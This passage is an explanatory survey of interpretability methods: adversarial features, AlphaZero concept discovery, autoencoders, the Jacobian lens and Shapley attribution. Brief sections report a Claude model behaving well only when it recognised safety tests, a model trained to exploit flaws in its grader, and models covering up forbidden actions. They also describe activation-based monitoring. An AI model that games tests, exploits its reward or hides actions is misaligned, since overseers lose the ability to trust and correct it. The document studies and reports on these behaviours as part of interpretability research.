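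Ilyas and colleagues tested whether classifiers learn from such patterns, using CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photos in ten classes. They altered each photo slightly until an existing classifier put it in a different class, then relabelled it with that class. To a person, the resulting collection looks mislabelled throughout, with dogs marked as cats and ships marked as frogs. They trained a new classifier on this collection and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photos. If the alterations had been meaningless, the new classifier should have done no better than guessing, which scores 10%.

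In one version, the researchers chose each new label at random. In a stricter version, they gave every class a fixed wrong label, so that all dogs might be labeled as cats. A classifier that learned from the visible content of those photos would then label real dogs as cats. The researchers also repeated the experiment on a restricted version of ImageNet, a larger collection.

| Training photos | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on restricted ImageNet |
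|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photos, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photos, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photos, fixed wrong labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The bottom row is the most striking because the classifier still did far better than chance even though the visible content pointed away from the right answer. Another researcher found, and Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge, that traces of visible patterns may have helped the classifier a little in the random version.

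The result also helps explain why an image altered to fool one classifier often fools another trained separately. Both have learned the same patterns. Among five network designs, those that learned more from the relabelled photos were also fooled more often by such images.

Ilyas and colleagues argue that as long as a classifier relies on fragile patterns that people cannot perceive, no explanation of it can be both meaningful to people and faithful to what actually produced the output. An explanation that points to the cat's ears, for example, would be easy to follow but partly false. The only solution they see is to train models to rely on what people can perceive. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical reading of the experiments, notes that classifiers trained without the fragile patterns were harder to fool but less accurate on natural images.

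Later work has qualified the basic finding without overturning it. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) divides the fragile patterns into two kinds. Some are artefacts of the image collection, unrelated to what people see. Others are tied to visible patterns and look meaningless only in isolation, so they may be easier to interpret than the altered images suggest. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes the theory but still describes the patterns as noise-like and meaningless to people. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes a class of "adversarial bugs", altered images that exploit a weakness in one set of weights instead of a pattern in the data. Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for such cases.

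It is also unclear why people miss the patterns. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* suggests that human eyesight may be too coarse, or that people cannot take in a pattern spread across a whole image. It also raises the question of whether people would use the patterns if they could see them. They might reasonably use a real regularity of cats, but not an artefact of how someone collected the photos, which a developer would want to remove.

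Researchers could show that the images contained something predictive and measure how much it helped, but they could not say what it was, as they could with the addition network's procedure.

### The case for new words

One response is to coin new words. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues for this on the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently, even where they seem to agree. In 2017 OpenAI researchers found a single unit in a language model that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the sentiment neuron. Hewitt and colleagues would give whatever it tracks its own name. The familiar word makes it easy to stop looking, and a new one would remind researchers that what the unit tracks probably differs from human sentiment in ways they have yet to discover.

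A new word should also have a useful level of detail. A complete list of a network's calculations is exact but too detailed to be useful, and a remark such as "it likes to attack" is too vague to help anyone predict what the program will do next. Words that survive in a language fall between these extremes, and people can combine them with other words. Hewitt and colleagues add that a new word has to refer to something just beyond what the learner already understands, or nobody can learn it.

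To show that the idea can work in practice, they added invented words to the vocabulary of Gemma, a language model from Google. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers. They trained only the lists for the new words, using pairs of answers in which one was better than the other, and left the rest of the model unchanged. If a prompt contains none of the new words, the model therefore works exactly as it did before.

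One invented word meant keeping to a requested length. When researchers asked the ordinary model for answers of several hundred words, it never met the length requirement on the instructions they tested. When they replaced "ensure" with the new word in the same request, many more answers met it.

Another new word stood for variety. To test it, Gemma was asked to guess a number from 1 to 9 over and over. Random guessing finds the right number within ten tries 69% of the time. Gemma strongly prefers 5 and 7, and without the new word its chance of finding the number was only about 20% even after 100 tries. The word raised that chance substantially.

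Both experiments give the model a better grasp of concepts that people already have words for, so they are useful for control but don't show whether a model has concepts that people lack. A third experiment started from the model's own judgments. The researchers had Gemma score its own answers, then trained a new word to mean whatever separated the high-scoring answers from the low-scoring ones. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely good in this new sense, Gemma wrote an effusive one. When asked for an answer that was extremely "not good", it refused, saying that some recipes are unsafe. The average scores differed modestly, at 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5. The experiment revealed something about the model's standards, which the researchers reported in ordinary English.

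In answering the objection that existing words are enough, Hewitt and colleagues concede that it may be possible to describe any concept in plain language, though the description could be long and cumbersome. They reply that people with no word for "house" would find it hard to talk about houses, and harder still to arrive at "houseboat" or "courthouse". This is a good argument for coining words, but it supports a weaker claim than the one in their title, because it presents the missing vocabulary as an inconvenience rather than a barrier.

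They also consider the view that larger models will come to share human concepts without any help. They doubt it because a meaningless change to a prompt can still change a model's answer drastically, and because a machine that surpasses people at some task must be doing something people do not yet know how to do. Their main example is board games.

### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

AlphaZero is a program from Google DeepMind that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that researchers could predict many human chess concepts from its activations, although it had never seen a human game. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for AlphaZero's concepts that human players lack.

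AlphaZero picks a move by exploring a tree of possible continuations. Schut and colleagues took positions where two versions of the program, slightly different in strength, disagreed about the best move. They compared the continuation that AlphaZero preferred with continuations it rejected, and searched for a direction in the activations that gave a higher reading at every step of the preferred one:

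v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

Here v is the direction, z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations at step t of the preferred and the rejected continuation, and the dot stands for the usual weighted sum. Many directions satisfy the condition, so they chose one that was as sparse as possible, with most entries at or near zero. They did not need to know what the direction meant to do this.

They then discarded most of what they had found. They define a concept as useful knowledge that can be passed on, so they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that exemplified the direction and checked whether it found better moves in new positions. This student could not already know the concept, meaning that it had to agree with the full program on fewer than a fifth of the moves, and this requirement eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. A novelty test removed 27.1% of the rest. It kept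 a direction only if the researchers could reconstruct it more accurately from AlphaZero's activations on its own games than from its activations on grandmasters' games. "Novel" here means poorly represented in games that people have played, though people may still know the concept.

The human pupils were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each got three or four concepts, in three stages with four puzzles per concept at each stage. They first solved puzzles unaided, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles that drew on the same concepts. Nobody described a concept to them or told them which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice.

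| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 of 52 (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king enough for White to give up the queen for a bishop and a knight several moves later and still stand better. Without that pawn move, the sacrifice would have lost the game. This grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for the concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards. Schut and colleagues describe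 the concept as using tactical threats to gain long-term advantages, but they say that this description may not capture it and that it is not obvious what its examples have in common.

A study this small can show that learning of this kind is possible, but not how often it happens or what caused it. It is encouraging that all four players improved, though the fourth solved only one more puzzle. The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, which with that average implies a standard error of at least 0.3. A gain would still be likely, but the evidence for it would be much weaker.

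The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied other AlphaZero puzzles, so the players may simply have learned to look for counterintuitive moves. The researchers had included such a comparison when they taught the weaker program. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, though they think grandmasters look for counterintuitive moves anyway. They call the study a proof of concept.

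An earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), concluded that AlphaZero's knowledge was "ultimately not beyond human grasp". The method cannot support such a general claim, because it showed the grandmasters only teachable concepts and would have discarded any that nobody could learn. The study does suggest that experts can learn a concept from examples before anyone has put it into words.

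### Distinctions that nobody can describe

*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) takes up the possibility that the AlphaZero study left open. It uses the term "xeno-representation" for a representation that a model uses but that corresponds to no adequate human concept. The paper distinguishes locating a representation from saying what it means, which researchers tend to conflate. Locating a representation means specifying where it is, detecting when it is active, and changing it with predictable results. The fragile image patterns show that researchers can do this without being able to say what the representation means.

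People who think AI models contain xeno-representations, concepts for which humans have no words, also have an explanation for why researchers seldom report them. Most methods begin with a human label. To train a probe, a small classifier that reads a property off a network's activations, a researcher needs examples already sorted by that property, so a search for deception can't turn up anything else. Researchers usually judge even methods that start without labels by whether people can name what they find. Familiar results are therefore weak evidence about what else the models contain. This criticism is sound, and it applies to much of the work on single neurons, where researchers counted a neuron as a success if they could describe it. But it only removes a reason to think xeno-representations are rare, without giving a reason to think they exist.

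A mathematical argument seems to show that some concepts can't be put into words. Any way of sorting a network's internal states into two groups counts as a possible distinction, so there are as many distinctions as subsets of the states. If the number of states is infinite, a theorem of Cantor's implies that no numbered list can include all the subsets. A numbered list can include all descriptions, because each is a finite string of symbols and they can be listed from shortest to longest. Some distinctions therefore have no description.

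The proof is valid, but it has little to do with neural networks. It applies equally well to the height of the mercury in a thermometer, if the height can take any value, which is no reason to think that thermometers track things human language can't describe.

Real computers also have finitely many states, as Pierucci and colleagues point out, so every distinction can in principle be described, if only by listing the states on one side of it. The difficulty is the length of the description. An activation stored in 16 bits has 65,536 possible values, and most ways of dividing these into two groups take about 65,536 bits, or eight kilobytes, to specify. For two such activations together, most divisions take about half a gigabyte.

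Any distinction that a trained network uses has a complete description, because the network's weights compute it and the weights are a finite list of numbers. That description may be useless. Cantor's theorem implies that some distinctions cannot be described, but no actual network could use them.

The shortest description of some representation might still be too long for anyone to follow. This is a more modest worry, and we cannot settle it by counting subsets. The addition network has more than 200,000 weights, yet a few lines of trigonometry describe nearly everything it does. Other networks may not have such short descriptions.

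Pierucci and colleagues accept that the argument is about possible distinctions, and that only experiments can show whether a trained model uses one that people cannot interpret. They report no confirmed case, and they present their catalogue of xeno-representations, with names such as "echoid" and "xenofold", as hypothetical.

### What would establish a case

Pierucci and colleagues propose three conditions for identifying a structure in a model as a concept or procedure that people have no words for. Researchers must be able to find the same structure repeatedly across different inputs. Changing it must affect what the model does more than an equally large change in a random direction would. Attempts to interpret it must give weak or inconsistent results while the structure stays stable. They recommend searching for candidates on one set of data and testing them on another, because anyone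 who tries enough directions and outcomes will find a striking match by luck.

The condition on changing the model's behaviour matters because activations can track something without affecting what the model does. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, distinguish three levels of evidence. A correlation shows that researchers can read a property off the activations. An intervention shows that changing the activations changes the output, on average, over the prompts they tried. Claiming that the output for one particular prompt would have been different requires even stronger evidence. They also warn that automated descriptions can score well even on random structure, so a good score does not prove that a unit has the meaning in its label.

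The condition about meaning is the hardest to meet because the evidence for it is a failure to interpret a representation. Researchers may fail because no human concept fits the representation or because they have not tried the right approach. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet. The neuron that went from "iy" to "diy" to "do it yourself" would have seemed arbitrary to anyone who had not followed it through training. Someone who knew no trigonometry could have studied the addition network for years and declared it alien. The 2–4% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B that Cammarata's group could not explain are an obvious place to look for xeno-representations, though they may yet turn out to have an explanation in human terms.

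Researchers can also make the opposite mistake. Barez and colleagues point out that several descriptions can fit the same observed behaviour, and that the choice among them depends partly on what the researcher cares about. A tidy label such as "sentiment" may therefore hide a distinction that people do not make.

To make a convincing case that a representation lies outside human concepts, researchers would first have to show that some numerical rule predicts when it is active on new inputs, so that there is a definite thing to describe. They would then have to show that every short description fails on the same inputs, including descriptions by experts in the relevant field and by AI systems. Repeating the AlphaZero experiment would also help, by testing whether people can learn the representation's distinction from examples. If they can, the distinction lacks only a name, but if they cannot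 even after long practice, the claim becomes much more plausible, though a better teacher might still refute it.

Comparing short descriptions requires a measure of how much each leaves out. Natural language autoencoders provide one by turning a model's activations into text and then trying to rebuild the activations from the text alone.

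## Translating a model's internal states into text, and what is lost

When single neurons looked unreadable, researchers trained separate networks, called sparse autoencoders, to rebuild a model's activations from a description. Natural language autoencoders later used the same idea. Both tools always lose some of the content, because a readable description has to be far simpler than the activations. The Jacobian lens, a third tool, identifies only words that the model is disposed to output and does not rebuild the activations.

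### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in a network with a few internal features from its learned list, which is usually much longer than the number of dimensions in the layer. One half of the autoencoder computes how strong each internal feature is, and the other half uses these strengths to rebuild the activations:

f = max(0, Ax + a)

x̂ = Df + d

Here x is the original list of activations, f is the list of strengths, and x̂ is the rebuilt version. Each column of D is the direction of one internal feature, with length 1. Training sets A, a, D and d so as to make the following sum as small as possible:

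‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the squared distance between the original and the rebuilt activations. The second is a penalty on how strongly the internal features activate, weighted by the constant λ. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could use thousands of features for every token, and the result would be as hard to read as the original activations.

The penalty also distorts the output. Suppose an internal feature is present at strength s and its direction overlaps with no other. Reporting it at strength f gives a squared error of (s − f)² and a penalty of λf, and their sum is smallest when f = s − λ/2. If λ is 0.4, a strength of 2 is reported as 1.8, and a strength of 0.15 is reported as zero because any positive value would add more penalty than it removes in error. Some later designs drop the penalty and keep a fixed number of the strongest features, which avoids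 the shrinkage but still loses the weak ones.

The output at this stage contains no words, so a person or another model has to read the passages where each internal feature is strongest and guess what those passages have in common. Guessing can go wrong in the same ways as labelling a neuron.

The unexplained remainder can be large. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing a language model's activations at one layer with an autoencoder's reconstruction usually makes the model as bad at predicting the next token as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Papers had reported the rise in loss on an ordinary linear scale, which made the damage look smaller. A rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, because each further improvement takes more computing power as a model gets better. The estimate relies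 on extrapolated curves, which are hard to get right, and it describes the autoencoders of 2024.

At the end of 2025, autoencoders still failed to capture part of a model's internal state. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that this error "shows no signs of going away". They also noted that larger autoencoders pick up concepts that smaller ones miss, so the error contains more than noise. An auditor who reads only the list of concepts an autoencoder identified could therefore miss one that matters to the decision.

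### Why Google DeepMind's team changed course

Nanda, who had earlier worked out how the addition network added numbers, leads the Google DeepMind team that studies how models work internally. The team had aimed to reverse-engineer networks completely and spent much of 2024 working on sparse autoencoders. It found designs that reconstructed activations more accurately with the same number of internal features, but could not tell how useful the improvement was. Perfect reconstruction would have been easy to interpret, but nobody knew how much error was acceptable or what an autoencoder with a given error could be used for.

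The team learned more from practical tasks. It had predicted that a classifier built on a few readable internal features would perform better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. Attempts to make models forget dangerous knowledge also went poorly. But sparse autoencoders were good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as signs that a model distinguishes between people it has learned facts about and people it has not.

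*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a case that made the team doubt that full understanding was necessary. When Anthropic ran its usual safety tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of bad behaviour had dropped to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction associated with being tested. When they subtracted it from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%, and sparse autoencoders did no better. Shone and Dunlap later found that steering models with individual neurons, which requires no second network, works about as well as trained methods.

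The DeepMind team gave further reasons to think that complete reverse-engineering was still far off. When researchers disable one part of a network, other parts often compensate, so the experiment does not clearly show what the disabled part did. Models also increasingly work as agents that take many steps and use outside tools, so the process to be explained is much longer. The team suspects that a network has some legible structure, which drives its main behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also matter for performance. It thinks the field's successes all came from the legible part.

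The team decided in 2025 to choose problems by their relevance to safety and to judge methods by whether they help solve them. One reader commented on the post that major discoveries seldom come with a plan for their use, and asked how Newton or Darwin could have met such a standard. The team did not propose that everyone work this way, though the objection would be fair if it had. It called complete reverse-engineering one bet among several and accepted that it might eventually succeed. Cammarata complains instead that researchers who use sparse autoencoders end up studying the autoencoder rather than the original model.

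### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic replaced the list of internal features with ordinary prose in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Their method starts with two copies of the model being studied. One copy, the verbalizer, receives the activations from a single token, inserted into its prompt where a word would normally go, and writes a few short paragraphs about them. The other copy, the reconstructor, includes only the model's layers up to the one under study and must reproduce the original activations from those paragraphs alone.

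Training tries to minimise the average squared error:

L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

where h is the list of activations, z is the text and R(z) is the reconstructor's attempt. The fraction of variance explained, the same measure as for the addition network, is then as follows, where h̄ stands for the average activations:

fraction of variance explained = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

A score of 0.7 means the rebuilt activations have 30% of the squared error that the plain average would have. Since √0.3 is about 0.55, they are typically still more than half as far from the original as the average is.

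The verbalizer writes nonsense at first because it has never been given activations in place of a word. To warm-start both copies, the researchers showed Claude Opus 4.5 many snippets of text and asked it what a language model might be thinking about at the end of each. They then trained the verbalizer to produce these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the guesses. This typically brought the fraction of variance explained to between 0.3 and 0.4.

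After that, training no longer uses the guesses directly. The verbalizer writes descriptions and gets a higher reward the closer the reconstructor comes to the original. The reconstructor learns from its own errors. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to its starting style. At the end of training, the versions in the paper scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

The error term does not require the text to be readable, and in early runs without the warm start, some verbalizers drifted into garbled text while their scores rose. To check whether the finished versions used a hidden code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so the reconstructor was relying mostly on the text's meaning.

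### The Russian replies and the false details

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, a user in distress wrote in English and mentioned vodka, and the model replied in Russian. According to text descriptions of the model's internal states, it was already representing the user as Russian before the word "vodka" appeared. It still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In four other conversations, with replies in Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, the language of the reply also appeared in the descriptions well before the reply, and other foreign languages hardly appeared.

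This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found it. Some examples paired a prompt translated into English with a response still in the original language. The model had apparently learned to look for hints of a user's "real" language. The discovery is good evidence for the method because the faulty examples existed independently of what the verbalizer wrote.

Editing the descriptions gives another kind of evidence. Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet about a carrot, and the description at the end of the first line suggested that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to one about a mouse, turned both versions into activations and added the difference between them to the model's own activations. When they made this change strong enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common rhymes, though the method worked only about half the time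 and some of the lines were odd. The description had captured, though imperfectly, something the model used.

Many of the details in the descriptions are false. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. In the version for Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about the theme of a text were correct, compared with 28% of claims naming a person or thing and 24% of claims about finer details. The share of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the descriptions for their themes and trust a claim more if it recurs over several neighbouring tokens.

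These rules come from claims about the input text, which anyone can check against that text. The claims that matter most in an audit are about the model's reasoning, and there is no text to check those against. The verbalizer is also a language model, so it may add an inference that the original model never made. Nobody can tell which part of the activations led to a particular sentence. A sparse autoencoder or a simple probe is less able to add unsupported content.

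The verbalizer can also miss information, because some of what is in the activations may be in a form that a model cannot put into words, such as the hidden trigger for a planted behaviour. Its output also depends on which layer it reads. The researchers made verbalizers for a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in the system that grades its answers, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes. The verbalizer for a layer just before the middle of the network mentioned the grading system, and AI agents using it could identify the root cause of the model's quirks without seeing the training data. Verbalizers for a later layer mentioned individual quirks but not their common cause.

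The computation required further limits coverage. The verbalizer generates about 500 tokens for each token it describes, so describing every token is impractical in conversations longer than about 10,000 tokens. In one safety test, the researchers sampled only 50 tokens per response, and they detected fewer cases of the model suspecting a test than appeared openly in its answers.

### Good reconstruction from false descriptions

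The warm start uses Claude's guesses, which may be wrong. Another group of researchers tested how much these guesses matter, using Anthropic's published code on Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open model from 2024. In a first experiment, they ended every guess with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." Further training removed it from all descriptions in fewer than 100 rounds, because a sentence that was the same every time used up space without helping the reconstructor. When Claude instead worked a love of Carthage into its guesses through metaphors, the theme also disappeared almost entirely.

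The researchers then told Claude to make every statement in its guesses false. For example, one guess about an advertisement for a Latin American textile workshop placed the craft's origins in Portuguese fishing villages. They compared the result with a version trained normally, and had Claude Opus 4.8 judge whether the claims in 1,000 descriptions were plausible, meaning true of the passage.

| | Ordinary guesses | False guesses |
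|---|---|---|
| Variance explained after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Variance explained after full training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after full training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

After training, the version with a false start reconstructed activations almost as well as the ordinary version, but 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Training made its claims only slightly more truthful, and made the ordinary version's claims less truthful.

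Descriptions can be false and still let the reconstructor recover the activations, because it only needs descriptions that differ when the activations differ. Suppose half of all passages are about dogs and half about baking, and the verbalizer writes "baking" for every dog passage and "dogs" for every baking passage. The reconstructor can learn the swap and tell the two apart perfectly, although every description is false. Translating the descriptions into French would not reveal the problem, because the topics would still be swapped. Anthropic's checks for a hidden code therefore cannot show that descriptions are true.

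A simpler explanation is that a few true words account for most of the score. Even when Claude was told to say only false things, it usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly. Earlier work had found that the final paragraph of a description, about that last token, matters most for reconstruction, and that removing the other paragraphs makes little difference. The researchers trained another version on final paragraphs alone, and it reached 0.67. If so, a high score mostly confirms that the verbalizer can identify the word the model has just read, which an auditor can already see.

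The test covers one small, dated model and used a fifth of the training documents that Anthropic used for that model. Even the ordinary version in this test made far fewer plausible claims than Anthropic's version for Opus 4.6, although Anthropic's reconstructed activations somewhat less well, with a score of 0.61. So a larger model may produce much truer descriptions, but we could not tell this from its reconstruction score. Nobody would deliberately start a real tool from false statements, and the penalty for drifting from the starting style may have helped the false statements persist. The result does not undermine the Russian case, because the evidence there came from the training data rather than the reconstruction score.

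### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in July 2026, turns activations into a ranked list of words by a fixed calculation. It starts from the question of how a small change to the activations at one layer would alter what the model says, either immediately or later in the text. The answer for one prompt is a Jacobian, a table that gives the change in each number at the last layer for a small change in each number at the earlier one. The lens averages these tables over many positions in a thousand prompts:

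J = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_t, for every position t′ at or after t

Multiplying a list of activations by J estimates their usual effect on the last layer. The model's own final step then converts that estimate into a score for every token in its vocabulary.

The averaging separates what an activation is about from its use in a particular sentence. Suppose, to simplify, that a pattern for France raises the score of "Paris" by 2 in a question about capitals and by 0 in two other prompts, while it raises the score of "France" by 1 in all three. "Paris" ranks first on the first prompt alone, but "France" ranks first on average, with 1 against 0.67.

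The lens often shows intermediate steps that the model never writes down. When Claude completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed the word "spider" in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

Each token in the vocabulary has its own direction, and there are more tokens than dimensions, so a mixture of enough directions could match almost any activations. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few directions at a time, typically up to 25, and call the set of all such mixtures the J-space. It contains the representations that the model could verbalize. They report that it usually accounts for a small fraction of the variance in the activations, and "never more than 10%" at any layer.

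This small part has a large effect on what the model can report and reason about. In one experiment, the model had to think of an item, such as a sport, and name it. In another, it answered questions with an unstated middle step, like the one about the spider. The researchers split each concept's representation into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it, then swapped one part at a time for the corresponding part of another concept.

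| What they swapped | New item among the top five answers | New answer to the two-step question |
|---|---|---|
| The lens directions themselves | 88% | 60% |
| The part inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| The part outside the J-space | 5% | 28% |

The part inside the J-space made up only 6–7% of the concept's variance in the naming task and usually 10–15% in the two-step questions. Most of the remaining effect of the outside part also passed through the J-space. When the researchers held the relevant J-space readings fixed, the figures in the bottom row fell to 0% and 6%.

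Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the J-space by removing its ten most active directions at every position over a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to output. The model could still write fluently, make sense of its input and draw many routine inferences, but it struggled with reasoning that required more complex internal steps.

In a smaller experiment, Claude continued a passage whose lines broke at a regular width. It broke its own lines in about the right place, but no number appeared in the lens. When the researchers changed every count in the forties to one in the sixties, the breaks stayed where they were. When asked how long the lines were, the model answered 46, and numbers appeared in the lens. The same change then turned the answer into 65. The model had used the line length in both cases, but the lens showed it only when the model had to report it or reason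 with it. If a language model judging loan applications were influenced by an applicant's neighbourhood in the same automatic way, an auditor reading the lens might find no sign of it.

The lens is also limited to concepts that fit into a single token, and its readings for roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. The average can be inaccurate because some positions contribute very noisy values. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that sorts activations into clusters, computes a separate table for each, and largely discards the clusters that give poor readings. In preliminary tests, it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably, but the method still produces one fixed table per layer.

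### Anthropic's change of priorities

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced a shift similar to DeepMind's a year earlier. The team had long aimed to break networks into readable parts and explain how these produce behaviour. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that it now concentrates more on work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on studying how models think at other levels of detail. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to obtain, but translating activations into text has been more tractable.

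Translating internal states into text has also become more urgent. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so monitoring only what a model writes may miss more. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking" at the time.

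Anthropic already runs monitors based on translation tools in its production systems. A monitor can get details wrong and still be useful if it flags the right cases for closer examination, whereas an explanation given to a refused loan applicant would need accurate details. Lindsey's team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, even in monitoring.

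## Why an explanation of one decision can mislead

Lenders usually get the reasons for a refusal by running the model on altered versions of the application and seeing how the score changes, without reading the model's internal states. Attribution methods use these runs to produce a list that divides the credit for an output among the input variables. The list resembles the reasons the law requires, but most applicants want to know something else.

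### Dividing the credit

Suppose two banks each use a model that considers two facts about a loan applicant, a missed payment (A) and a recent change of address (B). One model refuses people who have both, "A and B", while the other refuses people who have either, "A or B". Both models refuse a woman who has missed a payment and recently changed address.

The most common way to divide the credit comes from Lloyd Shapley, who worked out in 1953 how partners could share the proceeds of a joint venture. It starts from a baseline, here an applicant with neither mark, and switches to the woman's own facts one at a time, recording how much each switch changes the output. The order can matter, so the method averages over every possible order:

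φᵢ = sum over every S of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the credit for variable i, n is the number of variables, and S stands for each group of variables that leaves out i, including the empty group. |S| is the size of the group, and v(S) is the output when the variables in S have the woman's values and the rest have baseline values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the variables in S come before i. With two variables, the credit for the missed payment is

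φ_A = ½ [v(A) − v(none)] + ½ [v(A, B) − v(B)]

The missed payment gets ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = 0.5 at the first bank and ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.5 at the second. The change of address also gets 0.5 at each bank, so both would give the woman the same explanation. But if her missed payment turned out to be a clerical error, correcting it would get her the loan at the first bank but not at the second.

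The result also depends on the baseline. If the first bank compares her with an applicant who has missed a payment but not moved, the missed payment is the same for both, so the explanation attributes the decision entirely to her change of address.

One remedy is to credit groups of variables as well as single ones, which *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) justifies mathematically. In the example, a separate entry for the pair distinguishes the two banks. Under "A and B", each fact alone gets 0 and the combination gets 1. Under "A or B", each fact gets 1 and the combination gets −1, because the second fact adds nothing to the first. However, 20 variables form more than a million groups, so the list quickly gets long.

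### What attributions cannot guarantee

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proves that the problem extends well beyond toy examples. Its theorem covers methods with two properties. First, the credits add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline. Second, if a model adds up a separate contribution from each variable, each variable's credit depends only on its own contribution. SHAP, the most popular software for estimating Shapley values, and Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks, both have these properties.

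The theorem also requires that the variable can increase or decrease slightly, and that the baseline includes values outside the range the question is about. The type of model must be flexible enough to behave one way near the applicant and quite differently elsewhere, as neural networks of moderate size are.

Someone might use the attributions to judge whether a higher income would raise or lower the applicant's score. Under these conditions, no rule for reading them can guarantee better results than guessing. For any such rule, add the worst success rate among models where a higher income raises the score to the worst success rate among models where it lowers the score. The total is at most 1, and a coin toss also gives 1 because it is right half the time in both cases.

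In the simplest case, income is the only variable, and its credit must equal the applicant's score minus the average score. A credit of −10 means that she is 10 points below average, but the score could be rising or falling with income at her level. Both are possible because changing the curve at incomes far from hers can produce the required average without changing the curve near her.

Explanations of even simple models can mislead in this way. One example is the score ax² − x, where a is drawn at random from the standard bell curve. Suppose an applicant has x = 1, and the baseline values average 0 and their squares average 0.75. The credit for x is then 0.25a − 1, while the slope of the score at x = 1 is 2a − 1. These have opposite signs when a is between 0.5 and 4, which happens about 31% of the time. Bilodeau and colleagues give an error rate of at least 25% for models of this type.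 That minimum requires a baseline that averages about zero. With a single baseline value of 0.8, which their stated conditions allow, the signs would disagree only about 2% of the time.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so attributions could still work well for the models people train in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They checked whether attributions could show if increasing a variable would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the variable at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing on both questions. Methods that examine only the model's behaviour close to the example sometimes did better on simple tables of data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

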